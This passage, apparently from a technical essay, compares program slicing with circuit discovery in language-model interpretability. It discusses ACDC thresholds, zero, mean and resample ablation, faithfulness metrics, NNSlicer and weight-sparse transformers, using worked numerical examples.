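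To isolate one skill, such as induction, Chen and colleagues run ACDC on the original text and on two altered versions, one that keeps only the influence of the last token and one that keeps the other background influences. They select the paths that appear only in the original text's circuit. Removing these paths changed the model's answer on almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. The selected paths can't reproduce the model's output by themselves, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't form a slice. A programmer who found a slice too broad would normally choose a narrower variable, but no known logit or combination of logits isolates induction from everything else that affects the next word.

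### Accuracy and abstract slices

Some researchers measure only how often a circuit gives the right answer. This discards most of the output, since a circuit that barely prefers John to Mary counts the same as a model that strongly prefers John. Mastroeni and Zanardini's abstract slicing has the same aim for programs. An abstract slice preserves a chosen property of a variable and may change the variable's value. They illustrate it with this program, where the variable of interest is d:

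```
1   a := 1
2   b := b + 1
3   c := c + 2
4   e := e + 1
5   d := 2 * c + b + a - a
```

An ordinary slicer removes only line 4, because line 5 uses a, b and c. A slicer that simplified a − a to 0 could remove line 1 as well. If the programmer only wants to know whether d is odd or even, line 3 can also be removed, because 2 × c is even whatever c is. With b = 4 and c = 3 at the start, the full program sets d to 15 and the abstract slice sets it to 11, which are both odd. Exact slicing is the special case in which the chosen property is the variable's value.

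(The name has another use. Seok Hong, in *Abstract Slicing*, applies it to a method that makes static slices smaller by adding predicates and constraints.)

Another of their examples restricts the inputs as well as the property. A program reads n and adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, which gives n(n + 1)/2. When n is a multiple of 4, this total is always even, so a slice that deletes the loop and leaves the total at 0 is correct about whether the total is odd or even. The slice is wrong for n = 2, because the real total is 3. Such a slice is probably the closest thing in slicing to a circuit that researchers judge by accuracy on a set of prompts. It may be much smaller than the full computation, but it is guaranteed to be right only about one property on one kind of input.

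For IOI, the property would be the sign of the logit difference, which shows which of the two names the model gives the higher logit. An abstract slice would have to give the higher logit to the same name as the full model on every prompt, including those the full model gets wrong. Accuracy doesn't require this, because it compares the circuit's output with the correct answers, not with the full model's output.

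A circuit can be about as accurate as the full model and still disagree with it on many inputs. Edge Pruning's instruction circuit for CodeLlama-13B was right on 79.25% of the true-or-false expressions, and the full model was right on 82%. The two could disagree on as few as 2.75% of the expressions or as many as 38.75%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Scoring the circuit against the model's own answers, as Chen and colleagues do when they measure the effect of removing paths, is closer to abstract slicing.

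The answer key also limits which behaviour a researcher can study. Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone looks for a circuit for it. GPT-2 small, for example, gets only 6% of their multiple-choice questions right. Slicing does not require the program to produce the right value. Programmers who are debugging usually slice on a wrong value, and a slice that corrected it would not help them find the fault.

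### Scores that only have to stay high

A task metric is least like a slicing criterion when the goal is to keep the score high rather than unchanged. In the program from Weiser's paper, TOTAL is 12 when the inputs are 3, 4 and 7. A reduced program that gave 15 would not be a slice, even if the programmer preferred a larger total. But in a search for a circuit with a high logit difference, an increase counts as harmless or even as an improvement.

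Write L for the logit difference. When ACDC uses it as a score to keep high, it removes an edge e if:

*L(H) − L(H without e) < τ*

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand contains negative heads, which make the model less likely to give the right name. Suppose removing an edge from one of these heads raises the logit difference from 3.56 to 4.20. The left side of the test is then −0.64, which is below any positive threshold, so ACDC removes the edge.

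Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did not recover the negative heads at any threshold when it used the logit difference. The KL divergence should do better because it increases when the prediction moves in either direction, but in a run with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all from the hand-found circuit and none of them negative. The negative heads appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, in a run that also used a finer graph. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included some heads that were not in the hand-found circuit. Conmy and colleagues regard these as extraneous, although the hand-found circuit may have missed some heads.

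The KL divergence sets the right requirement, but a search can still miss the negative heads if its tolerance is larger than the effect of their edges. If the search instead only has to keep the logit difference high, no tolerance would make it include these heads. Some of the circuits that ACDC and the other methods found this way had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

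An obvious remedy is to ask the search to match the full model's logit difference. With G for the full model, the test becomes:

*|L(H without e) − L(G)| − |L(H) − L(G)| < τ*

Conmy and colleagues found that trying to match the full model's logit difference was unstable. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and an edge contributes 1. If the current circuit's logit difference is also 3.5, removing the edge lowers it to 2.5, which is further from the target, so ACDC keeps the edge. If earlier removals have raised it to 5, removing the same edge lowers it to 4, which is closer to the target, so ACDC discards the edge. Whether ACDC keeps a useful edge therefore depends on when it tests that edge. In one early run with a modified version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

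They also tried keeping every edge whose removal changed the score by at least τ in either direction. In principle this should keep the negative heads, but on IOI it recovered the hand-found circuit even less well than the plain logit difference did.

Mueller and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to two uses of the word "faithfulness". Some researchers use it for how much a circuit helps the model do a task, and others for whether the circuit includes everything that affects the task, whether it helps or hurts performance. Many papers search for circuits using one meaning and evaluate them using the other. Their benchmark therefore has a separate measure for each. Only the circuit–model distance (CMD) resembles a slicing criterion, because it penalises a circuit for performing better than the full model as well as for performing worse. Arad and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining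 the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD when it compares methods on this benchmark.

However, CMD can also favour circuits without negative heads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method which correctly identifies a negative component will include it in the circuit, which lowers faithfulness and can make CMD worse. Suppose a model has three heads that each add 2 to the logit difference and a fourth that subtracts 2, for a total of 4. If a circuit may contain only two heads, two helpful heads give 4, matching the full model, while one helpful head and the negative head give 0.

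By the standards of slicing, the circuit with two helpful heads is correct. It omits one head that adds 2 and another that subtracts 2, just as a slicer may delete both x = x + 1 and x = x − 1, because removing the pair leaves the value specified by the criterion unchanged. A researcher who regards the missing negative head as an error wants to know how the model arrives at its output, and a criterion defined only on the output doesn't require the circuit to show that. Korel and Laski's requirement that a slice follow the original path partly addresses this for programs, but only by constraining which statements run and in what order.

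### Slicers that accept an approximate match

A defender of the analogy can reply that slicers have relaxed the test of equality too. Yoo and colleagues did so for picture description languages, in which code draws a diagram. Their version of ORBS uses an image cropped from the finished picture as its criterion, instead of a variable, and searches for the lines of code that draw that part.

After each deletion, the tool draws the picture again and searches it for the area that best matches the cropped image. For each possible position, it compares the pixels:

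*R = sum of (T − I)² / √(sum of T² × sum of I²)*

T is the brightness of a pixel in the cropped image and I is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the picture. If the cropped image has two pixels, with values 3 and 4, and the corresponding pixels in the picture have the same values, R is 0. If the picture has 4 and 3 instead, R is 2/25, or 0.08.

Even the original picture doesn't score exactly 0, because converting a drawing into pixels and compressing the image introduce small errors. The tool therefore measures the original picture's score, R₀, and accepts a deletion whenever the new score is no higher than R₀.

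Yoo and colleagues took 25 slices of five pictures. The slices left out 27% to 98% of the code, and 85% on average. The smallest kept four of 262 lines, enough to start a picture, set the height and width of an ellipse, and draw it. A longer paper, *Observational slicing based on visual semantics* (Yoo, Binkley and Eastman, 2016), reports an average reduction of 83% and describes an improved version of the tool.

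The relaxed test sometimes kept too much and sometimes removed too much. In one picture, the tool kept an unneeded diagonal line because deleting it shifted the rest of the drawing by a fraction of a pixel, which slightly blurred the edges and raised the score. Other slices lost part of the cropped image. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which treats a missing line the same as an extra one. They consider this a defect because a slice should contain at least everything in the criterion.

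These slices use a single score with a cut-off instead of requiring identical values, and they are still recognisably slices. Matching only approximately therefore doesn't stop a circuit from being like a slice. The picture slicer also shares a weakness with circuit discovery, because its score can miss the loss of something important.

But R₀ corrects for measurement error, while τ sets how much of the model's behaviour the researcher is willing to lose for a smaller circuit. R₀ is the error that remains when the picture slicer compares the original picture with a piece of itself, and the user doesn't choose it. The slicer applies the same R₀ to every candidate, so a long series of deletions can't gradually raise the score. The user does choose τ, and ACDC applies it to each removal separately. If ACDC followed the picture slicer's rule, its threshold would be the full model's divergence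 from itself, which is exactly 0. It could then remove an edge only if the circuit's predictions still matched the full model's exactly, which in GPT-2 small would leave nearly the whole graph in place.

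## What removing a part means in a program and in a network

When a slicer deletes a statement, the rules of the programming language determine what the remaining program does, so nobody has to choose a replacement value. In Gallagher and Binkley's six-line example, deleting line 5 (a = 21) leaves a with the value 20 from line 3, so c becomes 22.

A neural network has no such rule. A component adds up the values from its incoming edges, so a removed edge must still contribute some number. Dropping its term from the sum has the same effect as setting the edge to zero, and the rest of the network was trained with that term present. The researcher has to choose a replacement value, and the choice affects the result.

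### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers mostly use three replacements, and each answers a different question about what would have happened:

- Zero ablation sets the value to zero. What would the model do if this component contributed nothing?
- Mean ablation uses the component's average value over a reference set of prompts. What would the model do if the component contributed its usual amount, whatever the current prompt?
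- Resample ablation uses the value from a run on another prompt, as ACDC does with its corrupted prompts. What would the model do if only this component had received the other prompt?

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

*output on this prompt = average output + deviation on this prompt*

Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the deviation with the one from another prompt.

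Suppose an edge in GPT-2 small signals that a person's name should come next. The metric is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "the", and each unit the edge carries adds 1 to the metric. On the original prompt, the edge carries 3.0 and the metric is 3.5. The corrupted prompt has different names, but a name should still come next, so the edge carries 3.0 there too.

| Replacement | Value on the edge | Metric | Measured effect |
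|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.5 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Mean over prompts of the same form | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, a search would keep this edge under the first two replacements and discard it under the last two. Mean ablation falls into both groups because its result depends on the reference set.

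Resample ablation doesn't always give the smallest effect. Suppose another edge carries +1 when the right name comes first in the sentence and −1 when it comes second, and that each unit adds 1 to the logit difference. On a prompt where the right name comes first, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 1. Mean ablation does the same if the reference set contains equal numbers of both orders. Resample ablation using a corrupted prompt with the opposite order lowers it by 2.

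Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two by ablating the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks. For Llama, Mistral and three other model families, whose average activations were close to zero, the performance drops from the two methods had correlations of at least 0.988. For GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Since much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, the choice between zero and mean ablation probably matters more in that research than it would for many newer models.

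### Activations outside the normal range

A common objection to zero and mean ablation is that they can give the network values that never occur in normal use. The second edge above always carries +1 or −1, so its mean of 0 never occurs on a real prompt. A later component's response to such a value may reveal little about how the model normally works. Conmy and colleagues cite this argument, which Lawrence Chan and others made in 2022, as a reason to prefer values from another prompt.

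But resample ablation can have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a layer's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its rim. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each number is normal on its own. Edge ablation routinely makes combinations like this, because each component receives a sum of some values from the original prompt and others from the corrupted one.

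Moving an activation outside its normal range is sometimes harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a change v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing after that step is affected. A change is dangerous when it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This pathway might even produce the output the researcher expected, which would seem to confirm a false explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the two cases are hard to tell apart, since in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

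Deleting code can also put a program into a state that the original never reaches. When critical slicing failed on the C program, the program divided by zero and crashed, so the error was obvious. A transformer will normally turn whatever numbers it receives into a prediction, so a state that the original network never reaches can go unnoticed.

### ACDC on compiled models

On the two Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly with activations from corrupted inputs but perfectly with zeros. On the three language tasks with known circuits, zeros made the results worse. The table shows how well ACDC recovered each reference circuit, with 1 being perfect:

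| Task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's (Tracr) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list (Tracr) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, trace the first result to a single edge. In the model that computes the fraction of x's, the edge from the input to the second-layer attention head supplies only the positions of the items. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another list. This changes nothing because positions are the same in every list, so the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the position information, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit included this edge, so it was correct for zero ablation but not for resample ablation.

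When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges that resample ablation requires as the reference, ACDC and two older methods recovered the circuits for both Tracr tasks perfectly. The choice of reference may not explain all of the original low scores, because Conmy and colleagues had scrambled the positions in their corrupted inputs to make such edges matter.

Zeros probably suit these models because the compiler assigns each variable its own part of the residual stream, so a zero there means that nothing has written to that variable. Training doesn't give zero any such meaning in GPT-2 small.

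### How much faithfulness scores change

The replacement also affects the score of a circuit that researchers have already found. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for their IOI circuit came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, treating each token position separately. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

- Replacing values on individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100%.
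- Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole heads.
- Replacing values at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit, lowered the score.
- Calculating the averages from more prompts raised the score.

The first result is especially awkward because it comes from the version of the test that best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions. Miller and colleagues suggest that a different score might have led Wang and colleagues to include different edges. Comparisons between studies have the same problem, since no two of the seven earlier circuit studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed used the same ablation procedure.

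A test on sports facts shows that a replacement can add information as well as remove it. The model, Pythia 2.8B, had to name an athlete's sport, and the scoring considered only three sports. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used values from corrupted prompts (resample ablation), it was never right, because those prompts always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied evidence for a wrong answer.

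Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide what they want the circuit to explain before choosing an ablation. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to select the right name once the model is going to output one. On this view, the 3.0 and the 0 in the table of replacements are both correct measurements of different things.

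### What recent studies recommend

Researchers still disagree about which replacement to use. Mueller and colleagues use corrupted prompts throughout their benchmark and fix the pairing of prompts, so that every method is tested on the same task. In their comparison, EAP's circuit–model distance (where 0 is best) on IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03 with corrupted prompts, 0.29 with averages, and 0.30 with optimal ablation, which uses constants chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

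However, the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to evaluate the circuits, which Mueller and colleagues acknowledge favours methods that use them to find circuits. They also tested EAP on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the edges directly. Corrupted prompts did slightly worse there, scoring 0.73 (where 1 is perfect) against 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimal ablation.

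Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, prefer averages taken across all the training text. In one of their tasks, a small model that writes Python code has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. They found that patching between pairs made good scores much easier to get but gave less satisfying circuits.

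Gao and colleagues also respond to the objection that averages take the model outside its normal range. They argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the removed parts, in which case an unnatural value should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible when the aim is to keep performance high, but Grant and colleagues' hidden pathways are exceptions that would make a wrong circuit look right. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits do worse on a stricter test, which replaces each removed value with random samples of that value from the training text instead of its average.

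Zero ablation still has uses. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to test whether a model needs certain heads at all, and describes averages or corrupted prompts as often preferable for reconstructing a small circuit on carefully controlled prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also use zeros, but compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of components, since zeroing any large group is likely to do some damage. They repeated their experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

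Repeating an experiment with different replacement values can also overturn its result. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used resample ablation, circuits found with common or rare tokens did slightly better on tokens of the same frequency, as if each had specialised. The advantage vanished with zeros, but this is weak evidence because accuracy in the larger models fell almost to nothing. With averages, the circuits still partly worked, with accuracies from 0.14 to 0.68, and the advantage was not statistically significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the apparent specialisation came from the resampled values.

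*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports results for four replacements in a search for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one separately scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with averages. The paper's method, which ablates heads together, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four, so its advantage doesn't depend on the replacement.

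The most demanding approach is to require a circuit to work with every replacement in a given range. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit patching-robust if, for each input x in a reference set:

*‖C(x | α) − G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that inputs in a region Z can produce*

G(x) is the full model's output, α stands for the values of everything outside the circuit, and C(x | α) is the circuit's output with those values in place. The distance between the two outputs must never exceed δ. There are infinitely many possible α, so testing a sample of them can't establish this. Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network, one that receives x and another that receives any input in Z and supplies the removed values. Verification software proves a limit on the difference in output. So far they have done this for standard vision models from verification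 research, not for language models.

### Deletion can leave an old value in memory

Deleting code isn't always neutral either. ORBS will delete a = 0 if the memory set aside for a already contains zero. Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, give a more striking example, shortened here:

```
int f() { int a;  a = 42;  return a; }
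int g() { int b;  b = 42;  return b; }
main()  { int x, y;  x = f();  y = g(); }
```

The criterion is the final value of y. A dependence-based slicer keeps b = 42 because y gets its value from b. But many systems reuse f's memory when they run g, so b occupies the location that held a. If ORBS deletes b = 42, g reads the 42 left in that location and returns it, so the deletion passes the test.

When Binkley and Moonen compiled the program to WebAssembly, a format that runs on a virtual machine, b was 0 without the assignment, and ORBS kept the line. Deleting the line there worked like zero ablation. On the other system, deleting it left b with a value from another part of the run, much like resample ablation. As with the edge in GPT-2 small, whether the line seemed essential depended on the replacement value, but here the computer supplied that value and nobody had chosen it.

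To find out how often this matters, Binkley and Moonen sliced 69 C programs on 2,921 criteria. They used two ordinary compilers and WebAssembly, separately and in combination, which gave seven versions of each slice. Of the pairs of versions they compared, 77% were identical. The figure fell to 66% after they discarded slices that behaved unpredictably or did not contain the criterion in all seven versions. They conclude that the environment affects roughly one slice in three, although some of the differences are very minor.

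Their remedy is to accept a deletion only if the program still gives the right values in several environments. This generally produces larger slices, because fewer deletions pass. The method resembles repeating a circuit experiment with several replacements and has the same limitation, since a deletion that works in three environments could fail in a fourth.

These problems arise when someone removes a part whose value can still reach the output. In the six-line program, the static slice on c omits y = 67. Any other number in place of 67 would leave c unchanged, so nobody needs to choose between zero, an average and a value from another run. But deleting b = 42 works only while the memory happens to contain 42. In GPT-2 small, every edge can affect the logits, so the replacement can matter for any edge a researcher removes. In this respect, circuits and observation-based slices differ only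 in degree.

Binkley and Moonen can call the deletion of b = 42 a mistake because the source code determines what y depends on, whatever the memory contains. They note that the problem would not arise in a fully defined version of the language. By contrast, a transformer's definition specifies how to compute its output from all its components, but not what value to use for a missing one. A better compiler or a more careful experiment cannot supply that rule, so a description of a circuit is incomplete unless it states the replacement used to find it.

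## Why slices of a network are approximate

Even when a researcher fixes the replacement values, a circuit's output usually only approximates the full model's. Tracing dependences backward through a dense network returns nearly all of it, so a small circuit has to leave out parts that slightly affect the output. Researchers set a threshold below which they ignore an effect.

Program slicers can usually avoid this trade-off because many statements have no connection to the criterion. Lee and colleagues found that dependences in programs also vary in strength, but a slicer doesn't need to rank them.

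### How small errors add up

Suppose a neuron computes:

*y = 3a + b + 0.1c + 0.1d*

On the original prompt, all four inputs are 1 and y is 4.2. Removing an edge changes its value from 1 to 0, which lowers y by 3 for the edge from a, by 1 for the edge from b, and by only 0.1 for the edge from c or d. With a threshold τ of 0.15, a search therefore keeps the edges from a and b and removes those from c and d. The reduced neuron gives 4.0, an error of 0.2, which is larger than τ.

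As in ACDC, the threshold τ limits the error from removing each edge but not the total error. Lowering τ to 0.1 prevents the errors from adding up only by keeping every edge.

A search can instead compare the total error with τ. It would then remove c, keep d and stop at an error of 0.1. This rule is better because it limits the error on the prompts the search uses, but the error is still not zero, because an exact slice of this neuron needs all four edges.

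### How NNSlicer scores neurons

*Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ziqi Zhang, Yuanchun Li and colleagues, describes NNSlicer, a tool that works on convolutional networks, which classify images by passing small filters over them. The nodes of its graph are single neurons and the edges are the weighted connections between them, called synapses, so the graph is much finer than the usual graph of GPT-2 small.

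The slicing criterion is C = (I, O), where I is a set of inputs and O is a set of output neurons. In an image classifier, each output neuron stands for a category, so a criterion might consist of three photographs of cats and the "cat" neuron. The slice contains the neurons and synapses that contribute "significantly" to those outputs on those inputs. No definition of a program slice includes the word "significantly". Zhang and colleagues explain that an instruction either affects the criterion or doesn't, while almost all neurons affect it to varying degrees.

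NNSlicer works in three phases:

1. Profiling: run all the training data through the network and record each neuron's average activation. This happens only once for each network.
2. Forward analysis: run an input from I and subtract the average from each neuron's activation. The difference, Δ, measures how unusual the neuron's response is.
3. Backward analysis: start from the neurons in O and work back through the network, scoring the inputs of each neuron along the way.

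Subtracting the average keeps a neuron that outputs a large number for every image from seeming important for all of them. But it has the same drawback as mean ablation, because a neuron whose output never changes gets a score of zero even if the network relies on it.

Most neurons compute a weighted sum of their inputs. For such a neuron n, NNSlicer calculates the contribution of input i as:

*contribution = Cₙ × Δy × wᵢΔxᵢ*

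Cₙ is the score n has already received, Δy is n's difference from its average, wᵢ is the weight of the synapse, and Δxᵢ is the input's difference from its average. If Cₙ is positive, the contribution is positive when the input pushed n in the direction n moved, and negative when it pushed n the other way.

As an example, take a neuron that computes y = 2a − b + 0.1c. Its inputs all average 1, so y averages 1.1. On the chosen image, a is 2, b is 1.5 and c is 2, which makes y equal to 2.7 and Δy equal to 1.6. If Cₙ is 1, the contributions are:

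| Input | Weight | Difference from average | Weight × difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| b | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

NNSlicer then sorts the contributions by size and drops as many of the smallest as it can while their combined effect, as a share of y, stays below a threshold θ. Dropping c changes y by 0.1, or 3.7%. Dropping both c and b changes it by 0.4, or 14.8%. With θ set to 0.1 (10%), NNSlicer drops only c.

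NNSlicer adds 1 to the score of a and subtracts 1 from the score of b. It records only the signs because contributions from different kinds of operation can be on very different scales. It does the same for the synapses, then moves back to a and b and scores their inputs. If I contains several images, it adds up the scores from all of them. The slice consists of every neuron and synapse with a non-zero total.

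Unlike τ in the earlier example, θ limits the combined error from everything dropped at a neuron. It does not limit the error at the output, because later neurons can magnify the errors they receive. Suppose a later neuron computes z = 10y − 40. When y is 4.2, z is 2. If NNSlicer drops one small input and y becomes 4.1, an error of 2.4%, then z falls to 1, an error of 50%.

Adding up signs also causes errors. A neuron that raises one chosen output and lowers another gets +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the slice omits it although it affects both. This error can't occur in a dependence-based program slicer, because it keeps any statement with at least one dependence that leads to the criterion.

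For a single image, some parts of a network can be left out without changing the output. A rectifier, a common operation in these networks, outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so setting that output to zero changes nothing, and NNSlicer stops tracing there. The weakness is that NNSlicer can then leave out a neuron that switched the rectifier off. Korel and Laski's dynamic slices can also omit more because they cover only one run, but they can miss a test that prevented a line from running. In GPT-2 small, fewer neurons can be left out without changing the output, because they use a smoother function whose output is almost never exactly zero.

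### What NNSlicer's slices can do

Zhang and colleagues tried the slices in three applications. The first was detecting adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They sliced the network ResNet10 on 10,000 normal images and trained a decision tree to predict an image's category from its slice alone. If the tree and the network assign a new image to different categories, the system flags it as adversarial.

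Across 17 kinds of attack, the system caught every adversarial image (a recall of 1.0), and 83% of the images it flagged were adversarial (a precision of 0.83). The test paired each adversarial image with its normal original, so the system wrongly flagged about one normal image in five. In ordinary use, where attacks are presumably rare, most flagged images would be normal. An older method that follows only positive contributions also had a recall of 1.0, but its precision was 0.67. A classifier trained on the network's raw activations did worse, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.62.

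These results show that the slices carry information about how the network reached its decision, but not that a slice can reproduce the decision. The pruning test comes closer to measuring whether it can. The researchers chose some of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They scored every synapse for those categories and removed the lowest-scoring ones in each layer.

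With 55% of the weights removed and no retraining, the network was still about 80% accurate on the chosen categories. Its accuracy on the other categories fell much further, as expected if the slice is specific to its criterion. Removing the smallest weights instead worked well only until about 45% of them were gone. The slice was still large, though, and it only approximated the full network on the chosen categories.

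The third application was protecting a network from theft by hiding the half of its parameters that mattered most for certain categories. A simulated attacker tried to recover the hidden parameters by retraining. Even with 50,000 training images, the attacker's accuracy on those categories stayed below 10%. It was above 30% when other methods were used to choose which half to hide.

Slicing took about 4 seconds per image on LeNet (roughly 43,000 parameters), 39 seconds on ResNet10 (300,000) and 553 seconds on ResNet18 (11 million). Processing images in batches cut these times to about 0.6, 3.4 and a little over 40 seconds per image.

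Zhang and colleagues suggest that static slicing might be faster and produce slices that don't depend on the input, but it would still need a threshold.

### Programs with dense dependence

Some programs are densely connected too, which might seem to undermine this explanation. A dependence cluster is a group of statements that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, so a slice that includes one of them must include the rest. In *Coherent Clusters in Source Code*, Islam, Krinke and colleagues looked for a stricter kind, in which all the statements depend on the same set of statements and affect the same set. They still found such clusters containing at least 10% of the program in 23 of the 30 programs they studied.

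In *Assessing the impact of global variables on program dependence and dependence clusters*, Binkley, Harman and colleagues (2009) studied 849 global variables, which any part of a program can read or change, in 21 programs. In more than half the programs, at least one global variable significantly affected the overall amount of dependence. In some cases, a single variable was the only cause of a large dependence cluster.

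If a program contains a cluster of interdependent statements, a slicer that reaches the cluster keeps all of it. The slice may be too large to help a programmer, but it still gives the right values. Dense dependence leads to an approximate slice only when the slice must also be small. A program slice would be approximate too if a programmer deleted every statement whose measured effect on the output was below some threshold.

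A better analysis could remove the superfluous statements from a large program slice without losing accuracy. No analysis could do the same for 0.1c in the neuron example, because that term changes y.

### Networks with few connections

If circuits are approximate because dependence is dense, sparse networks should have exact circuits, or at least much smaller ones. Tracr's compiled models support this prediction. The compiler creates only the connections that the written program needs, and Edge Pruning recovered the circuits of two such models exactly. However, these models are tiny and were not trained on data.

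In a more demanding test, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. A pruning method searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

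In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

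Although this circuit is small enough for a person to follow, finding it still required a target loss. Its two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. For a task about nested lists, the six channels in the main mechanism have 283 edges, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Following every non-zero weight backward would soon reach a large part of the network. If each component read from five others, five steps back could lead to about 3,000 components. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the string circuit from its weights alone, but they doubt this is possible for the nested-list circuit.

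An approximate circuit can still accurately describe how a model works. The nested-list circuit finds the nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

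*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continues this work at the level of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. The same weight may still take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Sparse networks therefore reduce the problem without removing it. They also need far more computation, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability. They have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the approach to produce models at the frontier of ability.

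### Errors in both directions

A circuit may contain edges that do nothing useful, perhaps because the search never rechecked them. Unlike a conservative static slice, it may also lack edges whose effects fell below the threshold.

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests that can detect both. They applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr models. The others were the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and Python documentation in smaller transformers. Their three strictest tests check the following:

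- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. The test allows a margin of 0.1, so the circuit may score higher on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. If they still rise and fall together, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.
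- Minimality: every edge should matter. To judge this, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and measure the change in score. They repeat this with thousands of random paths (a thousand for the smaller models) and compare the changes with the effect of removing an edge that belongs to the circuit.

The two Tracr circuits behaved as the tests require. Of the other four, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three tests, so each contains unnecessary edges and leaves out something relevant.

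Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's 1,041 edges, without making either circuit less faithful. Researchers had used both circuits as reference answers for judging automated methods, so some of the edges counted as "missed" were probably unnecessary.

The equivalence test measures how often a circuit scores higher or lower than the model, but not by how much, so it can't show whether an approximation is good enough for a particular purpose. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, because it would never score higher than the model, while a circuit that was 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would pass.

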